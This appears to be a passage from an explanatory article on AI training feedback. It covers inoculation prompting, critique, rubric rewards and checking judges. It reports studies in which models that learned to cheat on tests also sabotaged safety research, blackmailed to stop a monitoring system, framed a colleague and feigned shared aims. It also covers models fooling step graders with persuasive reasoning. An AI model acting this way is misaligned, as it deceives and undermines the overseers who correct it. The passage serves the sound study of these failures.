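In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation can also change what a model learns from reinforcement learning (summarised in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others *emergent misalignment*. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Both cases rewarded the same behaviour, so the difference must come from what the instructions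 implied about cheating.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They then checked whether the model would, for example, blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat did more of this than models that hadn't. If the instructions had called cheating acceptable, the cheating models scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat. However, they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from calling cheating acceptable.

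Before the reinforcement learning, they also tried to teach the model that cheating was acceptable by training it on about 56,000 invented documents. The documents described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Getting a model to agree that something is acceptable evidently isn't enough to change what it learns from being rewarded for it.

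Inoculation can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The trained model behaved well without special instructions. But it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when its instructions were merely similar in form to those used in training, including an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking".

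Reinforcement learning may carry less of this risk, because the model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with prompts that told it to answer wrongly. When they later repeated that instruction with other questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. When the instruction was only similar, the model that had learned from its own answers behaved well. But this kind of training didn't reliably help every model they tried.

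*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the internal states of small models. The unwanted behaviour returned more often when a request put the model in a state similar to its state during training. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model on requests that resemble the training tasks as well as ordinary ones.

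### Giving reasons

Telling a child "that stack was too high" conveys more than a scolding does. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes the same point about AI training, where developers usually reduce a comment to a single number and lose most of its content. If an agent skips a test before an update and nothing breaks, the number might be 1, while the comment might be that the update worked but the agent had no way of knowing it would.

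Developers can give the model written criticism and let it try again. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model reads criticism of its attempts, along with other attempts at the same task, and writes a better version. Training then includes this version, so the model learns what to do as well as what to avoid. This made training 2.2 times as efficient as using scores alone. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) similarly found that criticism and scores together worked better than scores alone on eight reasoning tasks.

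These experiments measured how fast models learned and how well they performed. They didn't test whether criticism keeps models from learning the wrong lesson from luck, which it would do only if the critic ignored luck. A critic with hindsight bias could persuasively explain why a sensible decision was a mistake, and a single bad lesson can do a lot of damage, as Nakayashiki's agents show.

A *rubric* instead gives the judge a list of what a good solution to a particular problem has to do, and the judge scores the whole solution against it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to catch right answers with bad reasoning. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which happens to give the correct answer of 1/4. Another example is a "miracle step", where a model gets lost and then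 suddenly writes down the right answer.

In one experiment, a model trained on final answers and another trained on rubric scores each tried a set of competition problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem. The model trained on answers solved 26.7% of the problems with sound reasoning at least once, and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Rubric training also reduced miracle steps, which are jumps to a correct answer without a valid derivation, by 71%.

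Many of these miracle steps probably weren't lucky guesses. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of bad reasoning. The model had probably seen some of the answers before. Running more episodes wouldn't correct this, because a model that remembers the answer gets it right every time.

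### Who checks the judge?

Models can fool a judge that grades how they reached a result, and *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges this problem with automatic step graders. A model can learn to show reasoning that pleases the judge without making better decisions, so feedback on the policy is only as good as the judge's understanding of that policy. An automatic check of the result may miss a lot, but it is usually harder to fool with persuasive reasoning.

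One response is to check the judge's reasons as well as its scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find faults in mathematical proofs and score each proof. At first, they rewarded it for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults. The judge thus had the same problem of right answers with bad reasoning. They added a second judge to check whether the faults were real. The average quality of the first judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

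The second judge also measured that improvement, so the figures don't rule out a mistake that both judges share. But human experts marked the final proofs, and the model trained with these judges fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The arrangement works partly because checking whether a fault is real is easier than finding one.

Developers can also use outcomes to test the judge instead of to reward each episode. Suppose a judge rates agents higher when they write long plans before updating a database. If updates with long plans fail just as often as those with short ones over thousands of episodes, the judge is wrong about what helps, like the parent who thinks slow walking keeps plates safe. The developers then have to correct the judge carefully, because if they automatically retrain it on whatever leads to good measured results, the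 agent may again gain from influencing the measurements, which MONA was meant to prevent.

### When each kind of feedback is preferable

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback when developers have a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on the process otherwise. For example, an engineer can measure a computer chip's size and power consumption without understanding why its layout works, but might reject a good layout that looks strange if they judged the design instead. A teacher, however, needs to know that an explanation is correct, because students will learn from it as well as from the answer.

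Developers also have more reason to score the policy when labels are scarce or harm is rare. The table lists the conditions that favour or count against each method.

| Feedback | Preferable when | Risky when |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | A reliable check exists and the agent makes many attempts | Serious harm is rare, or bad methods often succeed |
| Individual steps | A judge can recognise sound steps | Failures come from what the agent left out |
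| Stated confidence | Someone can check the answers, but the model is often unsure | Users ignore the confidence, or the subject is unfamiliar to the model |
| Approval in advance | The agent could influence later measurements | The best plans are beyond the overseer's understanding |
| Rate of harm over many runs | Developers can copy the situation and recognise harm and near misses | The agent behaves differently in the copies |
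| Inoculation prompting | Developers know that training rewards some bad behaviour and can't yet stop it | Users' requests will resemble the training instructions |
| Criticism or rubrics | The critic knows what a good method looks like | The critic judges with hindsight |
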